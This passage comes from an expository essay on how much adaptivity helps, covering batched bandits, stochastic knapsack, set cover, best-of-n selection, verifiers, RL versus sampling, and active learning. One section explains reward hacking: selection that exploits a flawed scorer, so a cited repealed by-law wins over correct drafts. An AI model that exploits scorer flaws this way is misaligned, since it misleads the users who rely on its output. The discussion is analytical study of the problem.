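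Whether one revision is "nearly enough" depends on whether losses are compared by difference or by ratio. For a hospital counting lost benefit, the first revision removes 990,000 of the 999,000 avoidable units, but a trial with one revision still loses ten times as much as a fully adaptive one. The differences lower in the table are less reliable because the upper and lower bounds of Gao and colleagues match only up to logarithmic factors, which at this size could exceed the difference between 1,585 and 1,000.

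Gao and colleagues proved that letting a trial choose its batch sizes as it goes can reduce worst-case regret by at most a factor of order *M*<sup>2</sup>, which is small when there are only a few batches. A fixed timetable for looking at the results is therefore almost as good as a flexible one. Flexible batch sizes can matter more in particular cases. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) used them to improve an earlier guarantee by a factor of up to the number of treatments, when most of the treatments are far worse than the best.

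Returns also diminish more slowly if the treatments differ by a clear, fixed amount. Regret under full adaptivity then grows only as the logarithm of *T*, so extra revisions can reduce regret further. With *M* batches, regret grows roughly as *T*<sup>1/*M*</sup>. For a million patients, that factor is 1,000 with two batches, 100 with three and 32 with four. Matching full adaptivity takes close to log *T* batches, perhaps a dozen instead of four or five.

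On the other hand, *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) shows that very few batches are enough for a related problem in which each action has known features and the reward depends linearly on them. As *T* grows without limit, three batches are enough to reach the best possible regret, and no method can do this with fewer on average.

### One look into the knapsack

The stochastic knapsack is a problem in which mistakes can be very costly. Each item has a known value and a random size, and a policy packs items one at a time into a knapsack of limited capacity. In the risky version, an item that overflows the knapsack forfeits everything already in it. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, compare this to a drone that collects samples on one battery and loses them all if the battery runs out. (This is Zohar Barak, not the author of the forklift essay.)

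For example, suppose a drone has 10 units of charge and can collect two samples, each worth 10 points. The first uses either 2 or 9 units, with equal probability, and the second always uses 5. A drone that plans to collect only one sample earns 10 points. A drone that plans to collect both earns 20 points half the time and runs out of charge and earns nothing the other half, so it also averages 10. If the drone can check its battery after the first sample, it can collect the second when it has 8 units left and go home when it has 1. It then earns 20 points half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 15.

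In this example, checking the battery once raises the value by half. Earlier researchers had shown that this ratio, 1.5, is the largest possible with two items. Barak and Talgam-Cohen proved the bounds in the table, which hold for any number of items. An observation in the table means checking once how full the knapsack is. A policy with no observations fixes the order of the items and when to stop in advance.

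| Comparison | Worst-case ratio is at least | Worst-case ratio is at most |
|---|---|---|
| One observation against none | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Full adaptivity against none | 2 | 8.47 |
| Full adaptivity against one observation | 1.18 | 8.26 |

The exact value in the first row is 1 + ln 2. No set of items lets one observation help more, and some sets come arbitrarily close, so the bound is tight. The 1.18 follows from the other rows. On any set of items, the gain from full adaptivity is the gain from the first observation multiplied by the gain from the rest. If the total gain can reach 2 and the gain from the first observation never exceeds 1.69, the gain from the rest must sometimes be at least 2/1.69, or about 1.18.

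Dividing figures from different rows of the table does not give the share for a typical problem, because the worst cases in those rows may involve different items. If one observation adds 0.69 and full adaptivity adds 1, the result is 69 per cent. Using 8.47 instead of 2 as the value for full adaptivity gives 0.69/7.47, or 9 per cent. For the drone, the share is 100 per cent, because it has only two samples to collect and one observation already gives it full adaptivity.

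The bounds do limit the share of the gain that one observation can capture on a particular set of items. Where full adaptivity doubles the value, that share is at most 69 per cent and might be much lower. If full adaptivity multiplied the value by 8.47 on some set of items, the share there would be at most 9 per cent, but nobody knows whether such a set exists.

The table for clinical trials has a similar weakness, because the worst-case difference between treatments changes with the number of batches. If the treatments differ by only 0.001, an even split of a million patients loses 500 units. Full adaptivity saves little of that, because a million patients are barely enough to detect the difference, so there is almost no gain for a few batches to capture.

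Barak and Talgam-Cohen also prove guarantees for more than one observation. When every item is small compared with the knapsack, their policy earns at least 1/8 of the fully adaptive value with no observations. The divisor falls to 6.75 with one observation, 6.3 with two and 6.1 with three, and it approaches 5.4 as the number of observations grows. The first observation accounts for about half of the total drop in the divisor. These figures are weak evidence about performance because they are proven lower bounds for one policy, which may do much better in practice.

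Their result for large items is stronger. If every item takes up at least a fraction ε of the knapsack on average, a policy that makes on the order of 1/ε observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, comes within a factor of 1 + ε of a fully adaptive one. Only a limited number of large items can fit, so later observations have little effect on what gets packed.

The cost of running AI agents partly motivates the work. Barak and Talgam-Cohen say that repeated follow-up questions and checks of a language model's output quickly become expensive and often add little benefit. They give no data for this claim, and their theorems are about knapsack problems.

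### When each round finds the next question

In other problems, every additional round helps. In stochastic set cover, a planner must cover *n* elements, such as the streets that a city survey has to include, by choosing as few sets as possible. The contents of each set are partly random. In each round, the planner fixes an order for choosing sets and a target level of coverage, chooses sets in that order until coverage reaches the target, and then makes a new plan based on what the sets turned out to contain.

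*Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna, 2018) begins with a simple example in which a planner must cover *n* elements. One large set covers all of them except one, which is random, and each element also has a set that contains only that element. With two rounds, the planner picks the large set, sees which element is missing and picks the set that contains it. With one round, the planner has to put the single-element sets in order before knowing which one is needed, and on average picks about half of them. For 1,000 elements, that is about 500 sets instead of 2.

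The next example adds a step. A first set covers everything except one large group of elements, chosen at random from many such groups. Each group has a second set that covers all of it except one random element, and the single-element sets are still available. A planner with three rounds needs three sets. A planner with two rounds has to choose either second sets for many groups before it knows which group is missing, or many single-element sets before it knows which element is missing.

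They extended this idea to *r* rounds and showed that, on some problems, every *r*-round policy costs at least on the order of *n*<sup>1/*r*</sup>/*r*<sup>3</sup> times as much as the best adaptive policy. They also found a policy that never costs more than *n*<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much, up to logarithmic factors. For a million elements, *n*<sup>1/*r*</sup> is 1,000,000 with one round, 1,000 with two, 100 with three and about 32 with four. On the plain scale, the first revision captures 99.9 per cent of this reduction, compared with 99.1 per cent in the clinical trial, but the cover may still cost hundreds of times as much as it would under the best adaptive policy.

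The *r*<sup>3</sup> makes the lower bound weak at this size. The bound is about 125 with two rounds and about 4 with three, and with four it falls below 1 and is uninformative. The hard problems must have an enormous number of elements before a fifth or sixth round is certain to matter. On each of them, however, *r* + 1 rounds are enough to finish with *r* + 1 sets, so the one missing round accounts for the entire difference between a small cover and a large one.

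*An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (Canonne and Gur, 2018) proves a sharper result of this kind. A property tester reads a few entries of a very large object with *n* entries and decides whether the object has some property or is far from having it. For every *k* up to nearly *n*, there is a property that a tester can check with about *k* queries if it may revise its plan *k* times, but with only *k* − 1 revisions it needs a number of queries proportional to *n*.

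The property depends on following pointers. For example, each entry in a list of a million might contain the position of another entry. The tester starts at the first entry, follows the positions for ten jumps, and checks whether the last number is even, which takes eleven reads. A tester with only nine revisions has to read one of these entries before it knows where that entry is. It would have to read half the list to have an even chance of including it, so nine revisions give almost no benefit without the tenth. The full construction adds error-correcting codes so that a list without the property differs in many places from every list with it.

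Canonne and Gur call this family of properties arguably contrived, and also give a more natural case. In a network where each node has only a few connections, a tester can look for loops of length 2*k* + 1 by starting at a node, finding its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. With *k* revisions, the number of queries does not depend on the size of the network, but with *k* − 1 it must be at least of order √*n* for a network of *n* nodes, or about 1,000 for a million nodes. That penalty is still large, though much smaller than reading half the network. For dense networks the penalty is limited, because a policy fixed in advance needs at most roughly the square of the number of queries an adaptive one needs.

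The penalty for using a fixed plan can disappear if partial coverage is enough. In Agarwal and colleagues' first example, the single large set covers 999 of the 1,000 streets with no adaptive decision, and almost the whole cost of the fixed plan goes into finding the last street. A town that can accept 99.9 per cent coverage therefore does not need the second round. If the planner has a fixed budget and wants to cover as much as possible, the adaptivity gap is at most a small constant, however many elements there are.

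That constant assumes that the contents of different sets are independent. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) allows results to depend on one another, as in medical diagnosis, where one test changes what a doctor expects from the next. It still assumes that the expected benefit of each test never increases as results come in. Even so, no policy with fewer than about log *n* rounds can guarantee any constant fraction of the fully adaptive value. On the order of log *n* × log *k* rounds, where *k* is the number of tests allowed, are enough to get within a small margin of the best known guarantee for a fully sequential policy. Binary search for a threshold is a familiar case in which each result determines where to look next, because it halves the range left to search.

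### Why some problems need more rounds

These problems differ in whether early results reveal which later questions matter. In a clinical trial with two treatments, the doctors know the useful question from the start, and it doesn't change. The first batch gives a rough answer and later batches make it more precise. Likewise, when a ball can go into either of two bins, the only useful question is which bin is emptier. In set cover and pointer-following, the next useful question is hidden among thousands or millions of others until the first result identifies it.

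This gives a rough way to estimate what a second round is worth. A designer can list the questions that would be useful after each possible answer to the first question. If the list is short, the system can ask them all at once and lose little. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, a fixed plan can replace *q* adaptive questions with 2<sup>*q*</sup> − 1 questions asked together, one for each question the adaptive policy might ask. Three adaptive questions become 7, and ten become 1,023. If each answer can take a million values, even two adaptive questions are too many to replace, unless most of the answers lead to the same next question.

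Both kinds of question come up in the town's archive. If the first search only shows whether a parking rule came from the council, the police or the county, the assistant could search all three sets of records at once. If the first search turns up one by-law out of 20,000, nobody would search for amendments to all 20,000 beforehand.

A few batches can fall far short of full adaptivity when early results stop predicting later rewards, even if the choice itself stays the same. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues studied bandits whose rewards can change in any way over time, and compared each policy with the best single action in hindsight. With *B* batches, the regret over *T* decisions is at least of order *T*/*B*, because the rewards can change just after a batch begins, and the policy can't respond until the batch ends. A million decisions in four batches could lose about 250,000 units, whereas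 four batches were almost as good as full adaptivity when the rewards had stable averages. With two actions, matching full adaptivity over a million decisions takes at least about 700 batches.

These theorems show when work has to happen in sequence, but not necessarily when an AI system needs agency. In the mathematics, a query is adaptive if it depends on an earlier result, even if a simple rule determines how. A few lines of ordinary code can follow pointers through a list or send a job to the emptier of two servers. A pipeline can also make adaptive queries without the model choosing anything. For example, a designer who knows that councils repeal by-laws can write one that always searches for amendments to whatever by-law the first search finds.

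A system needs to choose its next step at run time when its designer cannot write a rule for turning one result into the next question. For example, a council minute might say that parking on Mill Street will follow "the arrangement agreed with the railway". The system should then search for that agreement, a step the designer is unlikely to have planned for.

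## Choosing among a few candidates

The simplest choice a designer can grant is best-of-*n*, in which the system produces several complete answers or actions and a scorer picks one. This requires no planning of next steps.

1. Draw *n* candidates independently from the same model, given the same input.
2. Have a verifier score each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score and discard the others.

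The town's assistant does this when it picks among four drafts. No draft depends on any other, so the assistant makes only one decision. The width of that decision, *n*, is the number of drafts it chooses from.

### The gain with a perfect scorer

The win rate is the chance that the selected answer beats a single fresh draw from the same model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that if the scorer always ranks better answers higher, the win rate is at most *n*/(*n* + 1). The *n* candidates and the fresh draw all come from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the fresh draw is the best with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Ties can only lower the win rate.

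A single candidate has a win rate of 50 per cent. Choosing the best of *n* candidates closes at most (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the gap between that and a win rate of 100 per cent. This is 33 per cent of the gap for two candidates, 60 per cent for four and 88 per cent for sixteen.

The win rate has a ceiling because it doesn't measure how much better the selected answer is. If the quality of the answers follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best one keeps rising with *n*, roughly as √(2 ln *n*). In the table, SD means standard deviations above the average answer, and the last two columns assume that full autonomy would improve the average answer by 2 SD or 4 SD.

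| Candidates | Highest win rate | Share of the distance to 100% | Expected best answer | Share captured, full autonomy worth 2 SD | Share captured, full autonomy worth 4 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0 SD | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0.56 SD | 28% | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 1.03 SD | 51% | 26% |
| 16 | 94% | 88% | 1.77 SD | 88% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 3.24 SD | 162% | 81% |

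Four candidates could therefore capture half of the gain or a quarter of it, depending on how large the gain from full autonomy is, which best-of-*n* doesn't measure. Without that measurement, it makes no sense to say that a few candidates capture "most of the gain" in quality. The balls-and-bins problem didn't have this difficulty, because no arrangement can do better than one ball per bin.

### What selection does to risk

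Researchers usually measure how much selection changes a system's outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each output has become. Many earlier papers gave the divergence of best-of-*n* as exactly log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, but Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound. The bound is 0.64 for four candidates and 1.84 for sixteen, so a typical output of best-of-16 is at most about six times as likely as it was without selection.

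The true divergence can be much smaller. Suppose a model produces only two outputs, one good and one bad, equally often. Selection can at most double the probability of the good one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large *n* is. A small divergence implies that selection has largely preserved the system's general abilities.

It is less reassuring about rare disasters, because an average can hide them. A simpler limit is more useful here. Best-of-*n* can make an output at most *n* times as likely as it was in a single draw, because it only returns outputs it has drawn, and *n* draws give each output at most *n* times the chance of appearing. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) derives a formula that implies the same limit for a softer version of the method, which picks at random but favours high scores.

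The safety guarantee from best-of-16 depends on how often the model writes dangerous drafts. If one draft in a million contains a dangerous instruction, best-of-16 will return one at most 16 times in a million, even if the scorer ranks dangerous instructions above everything else. But if 5 per cent of the drafts are dangerous, the same scorer will return one 56 per cent of the time.

It also covers only one selection. If a system picks from 16 options at each of ten successive steps, a particular course of action can become up to 16<sup>10</sup> (about a trillion) times more likely. This makes repeated selection both more powerful and riskier. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* finds that when answers are made of independent parts whose scores add up, choosing among whole answers is much less efficient than choosing each part separately.

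For example, suppose an answer has 25 independent parts, each with normally distributed quality. Picking the best of four whole answers improves the total by about 5 standard deviations of a single part. Picking the best of four versions of each part takes the same amount of writing but improves the total by about 26, because a draft that is excellent in one part is usually mediocre in others. Real text doesn't divide into independent parts, according to the paper, and many scorers can't judge a fragment. Even so, picking more often may matter more than having more candidates to pick from.

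### Candidate opportunity and selection loss

No real scorer is perfect. Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, split the gain from selection into two parts:

gain over a random candidate = candidate opportunity − selection loss

Candidate opportunity is how much better, on average, the best candidate in the pool is than a random one. Selection loss is how much worse the verifier's pick is than that best candidate. Adding candidates increases the opportunity but also gives the verifier more chances to be wrong. Hong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss that, for a given typical scoring error, grows with the square root of the number of candidates.

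The test used a simulated robot arm that has to grasp a moving bottle. A planner proposes up to 32 movements, and the verifier must pick one before the arm moves. Recognising that a grasp has held is much easier than predicting which one will. Two programs used the same labels, from only 16 scenes (about 280 grasps). The program given a 1.2-second recording of the gripper closing ranked a successful grasp above a failed one 85 per cent of the time. The program given only the scene and the planned movement did so 59 per cent of the time.

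Hong and colleagues therefore had the first program rate many unlabelled recordings and trained a verifier to predict those ratings before the arm moves. The table shows how often the chosen grasp succeeded in 195 scenes. Near-ideal selection means trying every candidate twice, picking the one that did best and scoring it on a third attempt, which a working robot couldn't do.

| Candidates | Success | Share of the verifier's full-pool gain | Share of the near-ideal gain |
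|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 47% | 26% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 76% | 43% |
| 8 | 66.9% | 90% | 51% |
| 16 | 68.8% | 99% | 56% |
| Full pool | 69.0% | 100% | 57% |
| 16, near-ideal selection | 85.4% | – | 100% |

Four candidates capture 76 per cent of the gain this verifier can achieve and 43 per cent of the gain from near-ideal selection. With 16 candidates, near-ideal selection gains 37.9 points (the opportunity), and the verifier falls 16.6 points short of that (the selection loss). Going from 4 candidates to 16 added only 4.9 points, mostly because the verifier failed to pick far better grasps that were in the pool.

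A worse verifier can make selection harmful. Hong and colleagues trained a neural network directly on the success labels from the same 16 scenes. It did best with two candidates. As the pool grew, its success rate fell to 43.7 per cent, below the 47.5 per cent of random choice, so its selection loss exceeded the opportunity. However, a verifier based on decision trees reached 59.6 per cent with the same labels.

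Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. In a larger set of 512 scenes, a hand-written rule based on the geometry of the task succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best tree-based verifier trained on 16 labelled scenes and 69.4 per cent for its neural counterpart. In four other tasks, each with eight scripted options, a fixed order of preference came within 1.6 points of the neural verifier. Each option meant the same contact point or timing in every scene, so a designer could learn the best order in advance and leave the system almost nothing to decide.

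All these experiments were in simulation, and the main ones involved one selection per scene. Even near-ideal selection is limited to the movements that the planner proposed before the grasp began, whereas a fully autonomous arm could correct its course as the bottle moved.

### Selecting actions or retraining the policy

Another way to get better actions is to improve the policy that proposes them. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, using simulated tasks in which a robot picks up household objects. Their starting point was a general-purpose policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

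The weakest method retrained the policy on its own successful attempts. The best-of-*n* method left the policy unchanged and trained a critic, a verifier that estimates how well a movement will turn out, then used it to pick from 32 proposals. Full policy optimisation, using the OGPO algorithm, also trained a critic but then adjusted the policy until it proposed movements that the critic rated highly.

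| Lead over retraining on successes | Best-of-*n* | Full policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 26 points | 53 points |
| Many tasks together | 15 to 21 points | 43 to 50 points |

On single tasks, best-of-*n*'s lead over the weakest method was about half that of full optimisation. The weakest method had itself improved on the original policy, so best-of-*n*'s share of the total improvement is somewhat higher. Full optimisation can't exceed 100 per cent success, so the weakest method can't have exceeded 47 per cent, which puts best-of-*n*'s share between 49 and about 61 per cent.

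The critic chose from 32 proposed sequences of 15 actions, the robot carried out the first five actions of the chosen sequence, and the critic then chose from 32 new proposals. An attempt lasting 200 actions would include 40 selections. Even with such frequent selection, the original policy fell well short of the optimised one, apparently because it seldom proposed the movements that the optimised policy learned to make. When Korniak and colleagues tested the optimised policy, its first proposal was good enough without selection.

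The comparison therefore shows the value of better candidates more than the value of run-time choice. Both robots acted at every step, but their policies were trained differently. OGPO also used selection during training, gathering its experience by executing the best of 32 proposals.

In four single-task tests, choosing from 32 candidates worked only marginally better than choosing from 8 or 16. Choosing from 8 took 1.6 times as long as taking the first proposal, and choosing from 32 took 3.5 times as long. Korniak and colleagues suggest using 8 candidates for a physical robot.

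Best-of-*n* leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy can't lose skills it already has. After training on 144 tasks, none of which involved wine bottles, the best-of-*n* robot picked up wine bottles 44 per cent of the time. The fully optimised policy did so 12 per cent of the time, well below the original policy. But full optimisation did better on most other unfamiliar objects.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything to sampling?

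Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more for language models than selecting among candidates could. If it doesn't, a large enough pool of candidates would already contain much of the benefit that Gwern attributes to learning by action.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. With one sample, the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As *k* grew, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

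Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good lines of reasoning more likely but added no new ones and even lost some. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because for 24 of the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems the base model solved, at least one of its correct answers had valid reasoning.

Pass@*k*, however, counts a problem as solved if any of the *k* answers is correct, which assumes that the correct one will always be selected. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model with enough samples produced at least one correct answer to 98 per cent of the competition mathematics problems in one benchmark, but picking the most common answer, which requires no outside verifier, was right only about 43 per cent of the time. A trained model that answers correctly at the first attempt doesn't need this selection step.

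The replies dispute what a falling pass@*k* means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard training usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 samples are practically certain to include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied. In their experiments, continuing from the fifth pass through the training problems to the twentieth raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

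They also found that the trained model could solve some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, although the reverse was more common. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the usual way of running the training causes the decline. It is weaker evidence that training creates new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

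*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving steps that the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time. It will solve the problem about six times in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem 35 per cent of the time. Whether this is called a new ability or a more reliable old one, no practical number of samples from the base model would match the trained model.

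Other results support Yue and colleagues, at least for short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 samples. Much longer training did modestly improve reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect depends on the problem. Training improves selection on problems where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

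That seems about right for the small models in these studies, most of which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had far less reinforcement learning than the leading developers' current models, so the studies can't establish how much heavier training adds. If a designer has a verifier that is exact and takes little compute, as is sometimes the case in programming, choosing from a large pool of answers by a model without reinforcement learning may match a model trained with it. Without such a verifier, the designer can't get most of the benefit that the pool offers.

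### When more candidates make things worse

A scorer that works well on ordinary outputs may fail badly on unusual ones, and a search for the highest score tends to find those failures. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. In one example, half of the town assistant's drafts are correct and 49 per cent are wrong in ways that the scorer detects. The remaining 1 per cent cite a repealed by-law so precisely that the scorer ranks them above every correct answer.

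| Drafts | Correct answer printed | Repealed by-law printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 74% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 4% |
| 8 | 92% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

The first few drafts help a great deal because they nearly always include a correct answer and seldom include a misleading one. With 64 drafts, they include a misleading answer about half the time, and the scorer then always picks it.

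Random scoring errors alone wouldn't have this effect. If each score were the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error that varied as much as the quality itself, the winner's expected quality would keep rising with *n* and would always be 71 per cent of what a perfect scorer achieves. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows mathematically that best-of-*n* keeps improving if correct answers dominate the highest scores, and can get worse if wrong ones do.

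In experiments in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school arithmetic also rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, with several versions of ordinary best-of-*n*. A pessimistic correction to the scores kept accuracy rising.

Another remedy is to stop always choosing the highest-scoring candidate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-*n* achieves the best possible win rate if *n* is well tuned, but remains open to over-optimisation. The paper proposes a method that in effect accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold, and the method's performance never falls as *n* grows. If the town's assistant picked at random from the drafts that scored at least as well as a typical correct answer, it would print the repealed by-law only about 2 per cent of the time, even with 256 drafts.

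Softer selection has helped less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a rule that picks randomly from 75 candidates, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. Moderate settings did better than always taking the top score, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error. Keeping the number of candidates small takes no extra work to implement and limits the damage from any flaw in the scorer that inflates the scores of only a small share of candidates.

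### More candidates or more checking

A designer with a fixed budget has to divide it between producing candidates and checking them. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate, with the system submitting a random accepted one. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is correct, *t* the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then *a* = *tp* is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the chance that it is accepted at all. With *n* candidates,

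success = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. It approaches 1 as *n* grows, so success cannot exceed *a*/*s*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The table applies the formula to a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers.

| Candidates | Verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers |
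|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 43% | 46% |
| 4 | 58% | 68% |
| 8 | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 66% | 88% |
| No limit | 66% | 89% |

Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 8 points with the worse verifier and 20 with the better one. Additional candidates therefore help more when the verifier is better, as in the grasping study.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), where they trained a programming model on those of its own answers that a verifier accepted. Generating four times as many candidates improved the trained model by 1.62 points if the verifier required every test to pass, but had no clear effect if it accepted partly working programs. Wrongly accepted programs did most of the harm. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs made practically no difference, as long as enough remained to train on.

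At run time, wrongly rejecting an answer can also reduce success. In the first row of the table, the success rate with a single candidate falls from 30 to 27 per cent because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no second attempt. Iyengar found the same effect in real software agents, where filtering a single attempt at a programming task reduced success from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. The best plan in that study used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

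The formula assumes that all problems are equally hard, so it overstates the benefit of extra candidates. One model in Iyengar's data solved competition problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96 per cent of them. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. Adding a second model helped less than it would have if the two models failed independently, because they tended to fail on the same problems. For one pair, the gain was 1.6 points instead of 5.

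Repeated checking has the same weakness. Iyengar used a language model as a judge and compared a single call with a majority vote over nine calls. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls improved success by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. On competition mathematics, they made almost no difference because the extra calls mostly repeated the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

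Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, scored at least 2.5 points below the best plan in hindsight in some setting. Choosing the plan from a small labelled pilot came within 0.8 points of the best plan in every setting. How long to keep sampling on a particular problem is a separate decision about stopping rules.

A pilot also goes out of date when the model changes, because better models make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to catch. On a set of programming problems, the standard tests accepted 1.5 per cent of wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o.

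## Choosing which questions to ask or examples to label

Unlike picking the best of several finished drafts, choosing which questions to ask can give a system new information, and each answer can guide the next question. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in active learning, where a learner chooses which examples someone will label, such as which photographs an expert should identify. A passive learner receives labels for randomly drawn examples. Researchers usually compare how many labels each learner needs, because an expert's time or a laboratory test often costs far more than an unlabelled example.

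The saving from choosing ranges from practically nothing to a factor of 100 or more, depending largely on how much one answer reveals about the questions the learner hasn't asked.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose the examples are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is positive if it is above an unknown threshold and negative if it is below. A learner whose estimate of the threshold is off by 0.001 will mislabel one example in a thousand.

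A passive learner can only narrow the threshold to somewhere between the highest number labelled negative and the lowest number labelled positive. If it picks the midpoint, its average error after *n* random labels is about 1/(2*n*). It needs 500 labels for an average error of 0.001, and about 1,500 for a 95 per cent chance of an error that small or smaller.

An active learner can use binary search, asking each time about a number near the middle of the remaining range. Ten labels narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width. If ε is the error allowed, the number of labels grows roughly as 1/ε for a passive learner but only as log(1/ε) for an active one (Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2011, *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption*). For an error of one in a million, the passive learner needs on the order of a million labels and the active learner needs 20.

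The active learner needs fewer labels but just as many examples, because it must have a pool of at least about 1,000 unlabelled numbers to find one close enough to each midpoint.

### A circle on which choosing barely helps

Gonen and colleagues also describe Sanjoy Dasgupta's counterexample for linear classifiers, which separate positive from negative examples with a straight boundary. Suppose that 1,000 equally likely examples lie evenly around a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999, so 999 negative labels don't determine the last label. In the worst case, a learner needs all 1,000 labels to get its error below 0.001.

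No order of questions is better than any other, because a negative answer gives no information about the remaining points. A passive learner needs about 7,500 random draws to see all 1,000 points, but only because it draws many of them repeatedly. A learner that follows a list fixed in advance avoids these repeats as well as an adaptive learner does.

The circle example is this hard only when positive points are very rare. If the line cuts off 100 neighbouring points, labelling about ten random points will find one of them. Two binary searches then locate both ends of the positive stretch with at most 20 more labels.

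The disagreement coefficient measures how hard such a problem is. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, defines it using the rules that are close to the correct one. Take all the rules that differ from the correct rule on at most a fraction *r* of examples, and let *D*(*r*) be the fraction of examples on which at least two of those rules disagree. The coefficient is

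θ(ε) = sup<sub>*r* > ε</sub> *D*(*r*) / *r*

where "sup" means, roughly, the largest value over all *r* above ε. In words, the coefficient compares the share of examples still in dispute with the share that a nearly correct rule could get wrong.

For the threshold, the rules within *r* of the correct one have thresholds up to *r* away on either side. They disagree on a fraction 2*r* of the examples, so the coefficient is 2. When the circle has no positive points, 1,000 rules are each wrong about one point. All are within 0.001 of the correct rule, and together they disagree on every point, so the coefficient is 1/0.001, or 1,000. With 100 positive points, the coefficient is about 10.

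The coefficient θ predicts how many labels a simple method called CAL will need. CAL goes through the examples in random order and requests a label only if the rules that fit all the labels so far disagree about that example. To halve a remaining error of *r*, it has to look at on the order of 1/*r* examples. The rules disagree about at most a fraction θ*r* of these, so CAL requests about θ labels. Reducing the error to ε takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) halvings, so the total is about θ log(1/ε), multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the rules.

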